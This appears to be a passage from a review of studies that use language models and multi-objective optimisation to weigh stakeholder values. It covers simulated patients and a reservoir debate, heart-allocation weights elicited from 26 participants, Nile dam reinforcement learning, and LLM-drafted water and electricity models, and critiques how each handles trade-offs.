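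The larger Qwen3.5-27B never made that mistake, but it still picked the first option in 69 to 82 percent of the new comparisons that involved a trade-off. Not all language models have unstable weights, since GPT-4o mini's ratings in Chupilkin's economic experiment closely followed a weighted sum. But unstable weights are common enough here to need checking, because adding the outcomes to the order of the options clearly improved predictions of the model's choices for only two of the six pairings of model and role.

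The table shows what happened when the researchers used the inferred weights anyway. The range is for the weight on waiting time, and each letter stands for a way of running the unit.

| Agent | Range of weights | Outcomes clearly improve prediction | Average weights pick | Robust rule picks | Improvement in worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B patient | 0 to 1 | No | E | H | 28.6% |
| 9B physician | 0 to 1 | No | E | H | 28.6% |
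| 9B operations | 0.55 to 1 | No | B | G | 22.6% |
| 27B patient | 0.71 to 1 | Yes | B | E | 8.6% |
| 27B physician | 0.67 to 1 | No | E | E | 0% |
| 27B operations | 0.58 to 0.80 | Yes | E | G | 4.0% |

The robust rule changed the decision in five of the six cases, and its apparent benefit was largest for the smaller model, whose weights were least meaningful. For the 9B patient and physician, the range covers every possible weight, so the rule uses no information from either agent and picks H for both. No fixed weights select H, just as none select plan C for the reservoir. The range is this wide only because the model's choices revealed so little about how it weighed waiting times and opening hours. H may be a good compromise, but a hospital would therefore be wrong to call it "robust to the preferences of patients and physicians".

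A narrow range can also mislead. The 27B operations agent's weights ran from 0.58 to 0.80, so a plan that is robust to those weights is not guaranteed to suit a manager whose weight is 0.4. Robustness over an agent's weights covers uncertainty about the agent, but it would cover disagreement among people only if someone had shown that the set contains those people's weights. Boresta and colleagues say they did not test this.

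All the models in the study were small, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the second test. The larger model did better than the smaller one on several checks, so the strongest current models might pass more of them. Repeating the audit on any model takes few resources.

### A debate in which the supporters disappear

In *Who Speaks for the Water?*, Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas and colleagues (2026) simulated a public debate among agents over a proposed reservoir on Chile's Longaví River. Most of the agents represented small farmers. The others included larger farmers, heads of irrigation canals, a forestry company and the state agency responsible for the project. The researchers based the agents' profiles on interviews, a survey of 293 water users, and 456 press articles and official documents.

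In each simulated month, pairs of agents exchanged arguments written by Qwen3-8B, another small open model. A separate module assessed whether the listener had become more supportive of the reservoir or more opposed to it. The researchers ran four versions of the simulation, with a low or high chance of contact between agents, and with or without the local water users' organisation and an environmental group as additional participants.

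Support for the reservoir began at 41 or 42 percent and fell to zero in every version. The decline took 10 to 14 months without the two extra participants and 7 to 8 months with them. By the end, even the forestry company, which the researchers had set up as a supporter, opposed it.

Although the range of positions shrank, a standard index of variety across nine types of argument, such as fairness, water security and economic benefit, rose slightly in all four versions. An advisor that summarised this debate by topic could report a rich discussion without detecting that one side had disappeared. Environmental arguments remained rare, rising from 1 percent to 4 percent of the total when the environmental group took part.

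The state agency persuaded nobody in three versions and succeeded in 10 percent of its exchanges in the fourth. Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues link this to the low trust in the agency that they found in their survey. But they had defined the agency as a participant that collects arguments "without persuasive capacity", so its failure to persuade is weak evidence about real officials.

The unanimous opposition is also a doubtful forecast. The researchers warn that the language model may lean towards criticism of big infrastructure projects, and they had no real debate with the same starting opinions to compare with the simulation. This unreliability matters because an AI advisor that took its weights from the agents after a year of simulated debate could find almost no disagreement left to plan for, even though about two-fifths of the agents had started out in favour. Keeping the agents' positions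 from before the debate would at least preserve a record of that initial disagreement.

### Weights from 26 people

Asking real people removes the doubt about whether a simulated patient resembles an actual one. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people about heart transplants and, following their own advice, had them compare the results of whole systems instead of the priority of individual patients. In one comparison, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than the first, but also 95 fewer transplants a year and less access for patients from poor areas. Participants could pick either option or say that the two were too close to call.

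Fitting weights for each of the 26 participants, all from academic communities, took between 17 and 74 comparisons, with an average of about 40. The researchers then asked each person ten more questions. Weights fitted to participants' own earlier answers predicted 76 percent of the new ones, or 80 percent after leaving out those that were too close to call.

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a program to allocate hearts using the average weights. The table compares this program with the current US policy and a simpler rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life. The results come from a simulation that used records from April to December 2019.

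| Outcome | Average weight (standard deviation) | Current policy | Most life-years | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplanted within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
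| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically harder to match | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles a heart travels | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |

At the average weights, the trained policy reached 95 percent of the score possible with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients, and the current policy reached 66 percent. These percentages don't measure how much the participants disagreed. The weights participants gave to harder-to-match patients had a standard deviation larger than their average, which suggests that a few people cared about these patients far more than the rest did.

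In this simulation, the trained policy does better than the current policy on five of the six outcomes and worse only on distance, with hearts travelling 121 miles further. Anyone who can accept the extra distance has reason to prefer the trained policy, so its advantage over the current policy is robust across nearly all value weights.

The choice between the trained policy and the life-years rule depends much more on values. The life-years rule gains slightly more years of life and performs slightly more transplants, while the trained policy gives patients from disadvantaged areas noticeably better access. Under the average weights, the trained policy scores only 0.441 to the rule's 0.430, and a single average could hide a sizeable minority who prefer the rule. Scoring both policies with each participant's own weights would show how many prefer each one.

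### Two ways to train a reservoir controller

The choice of weights can also wait until after training. Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, built a test in which a learning program controls four dams on the Nile, including Ethiopia's new dam and Egypt's High Aswan Dam. The program sets water releases every month for 20 years. It gets four separate rewards for limiting irrigation shortages in Egypt, limiting them in Sudan, keeping Aswan above the level it needs to generate power, and producing hydropower in Ethiopia. It returns a set of policies with different trade-offs instead of a single policy.

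The researchers compared three learning methods with the kind of evolutionary search that water engineers already use and that was applied to the Red River. Their main measure was hypervolume, roughly how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies covers.

| Method | Hypervolume, as a share of the engineers' method | Policies found |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' evolutionary search | 100% | 327 |
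| GPI-LS | 68% | 41 |
| PCN | 10% | 51 |
| CapQL | 1% | 9 |

The gap is large, but the methods had different budgets. The learning methods trained for 200,000 simulated months, while the evolutionary search tested 20,000 candidate rules. If each test covered the full 20 years, the search had 24 times as much simulated experience. Osika and colleagues chose the budgets based on when results stopped improving, so extra training might not have closed the gap. Repeated runs of two of the learning methods also found different parts of the Pareto set, so governments could have seen different options depending on the random starting point.

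A high hypervolume doesn't guarantee that every party's favourite policy is in the set. When hypervolume is measured from zero, each reservoir plan covers a rectangle whose sides are its two scores. Plan C's rectangle has an area of about 0.20, while those of A and B have no area because each plan scores zero on one objective. Removing A and B, the farmers' and anglers' favourite plans, would therefore leave the hypervolume unchanged. With a lower starting point, both plans would cover some area, so the choice of starting point also affects which sets of policies score well.

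The list of rewards also favors some interests over others. Two of the four rewards concern Egypt, so equal weights would give Egypt's interests half of the total weight. None concerns the river's ecology. But the governments can at least see the four scores and argue about them.

Fu, Lin and Xiong (2026), in *MARLIN*, describe a reservoir controller that settles the trade-off during training. The paper presents safety, supply, ecology and efficiency as four separate objectives. The reward that each reservoir's program receives, however, is a simple sum:

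reward = safety + supply + ecology + adjustment from a language model

The formula has no explicit weights, so the scale of each term determines how much it counts. Efficiency, which penalises operating costs, has no term of its own, so its weight is zero unless the adjustment reintroduces it.

The language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads weather alerts, regulations and stakeholder reports. It sets both the adjustment and the weights on three rules borrowed from starling flocks. Alignment makes neighbouring reservoirs release similar amounts, separation keeps their releases different, and cohesion holds a region's combined releases near the flow its ecology needs. In one example, the weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in a dry season and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 after a chemical spill.

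Choosing between these settings is a value choice, even though they look like engineering settings, because moving from the first set to the second cuts the share of the rule that protects the river by two-thirds. That cut may be right during a spill, but people who depend on the river would be unlikely to look for it among coordination settings.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model works from predefined templates for situations such as drought, flood and normal operation, so whoever writes the templates largely sets the coordination weights, while the model identifies which situation applies. The model also has access to the preferences of 15 water districts, but a district could not tell from the water releases how much its preferences had counted.

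In a simulation with drought in the east of a region and flood risk in the west, the controller met 94 percent of water demand in the east, compared with 68 percent for a baseline, and prevented 97 percent of floods in the west, compared with 71 percent. Because it beat the baseline on both measures, a water board might adopt it whatever weights the board gives to supply and flood safety. But the study reports no Pareto set, so the board could not see how much supply it would have to give up for a healthier river.

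### Drafting the problem itself

Someone has to write down the objectives before any of these methods can run. Pei and colleagues tested whether a language model could prepare a first draft. ChatGPT 5.2 Instant turned a written description of the lake problem into a list of decisions, objectives and uncertainties. It then described the problem from two perspectives, combined them in one model and wrote the code. Pei and colleagues instructed it to keep multiple objectives separate instead of combining them into a single weighted objective.

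The draft needed few corrections. Over four runs, the average was less than one for the list of components and 2.5 for the code. In the run described in detail, the model first treated the lake's tipping point as a fixed number, although it depends on how quickly the lake clears and recycles its pollution. The code later searched for the tipping point in the wrong range, drew the natural inflow from a wrongly specified distribution, and looked for an uncertain quantity in the list of constants. Some of these errors were serious, because an advisor that misplaced the tipping point could call a dangerous plan safe. After the researchers pointed out the errors, the results matched the standard version of the lake model except for random variation in the inflow.

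The lake is a well-known test problem with public code, so the language model may have partly memorized the answer. To check for this, the researchers also tested it on an electricity market that earlier studies had modelled in different ways. Given a full description of the market, the language model needed about as much correction as it had for the lake. Given a brief description, closer to what a resident might write, it needed an average of 4.5 corrections in the first step alone. Its first draft omitted, among other things, the penalty a wind farm pays for delivering less power than it promised.

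So memory probably doesn't explain all the success. But in both problems the researchers already had a detailed description they treated as correct, and they kept correcting the model until it matched. In a real dispute over a river, people disagree about which description is correct. Testing the code can reveal a wrong formula, but not an objective that nobody thought to include.

The workflow can include asking a language model to suggest overlooked perspectives. In these tests, the researchers named the perspectives themselves to make the runs comparable, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would find a missing group. For the lake, they chose "local community" and "environmental regulator". ChatGPT described the community as industry and agriculture seeking economic benefits from activities that pollute, and made the regulator responsible for protecting the lake. The researchers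 accepted this description, which left residents who fish or swim in the lake without a perspective of their own.
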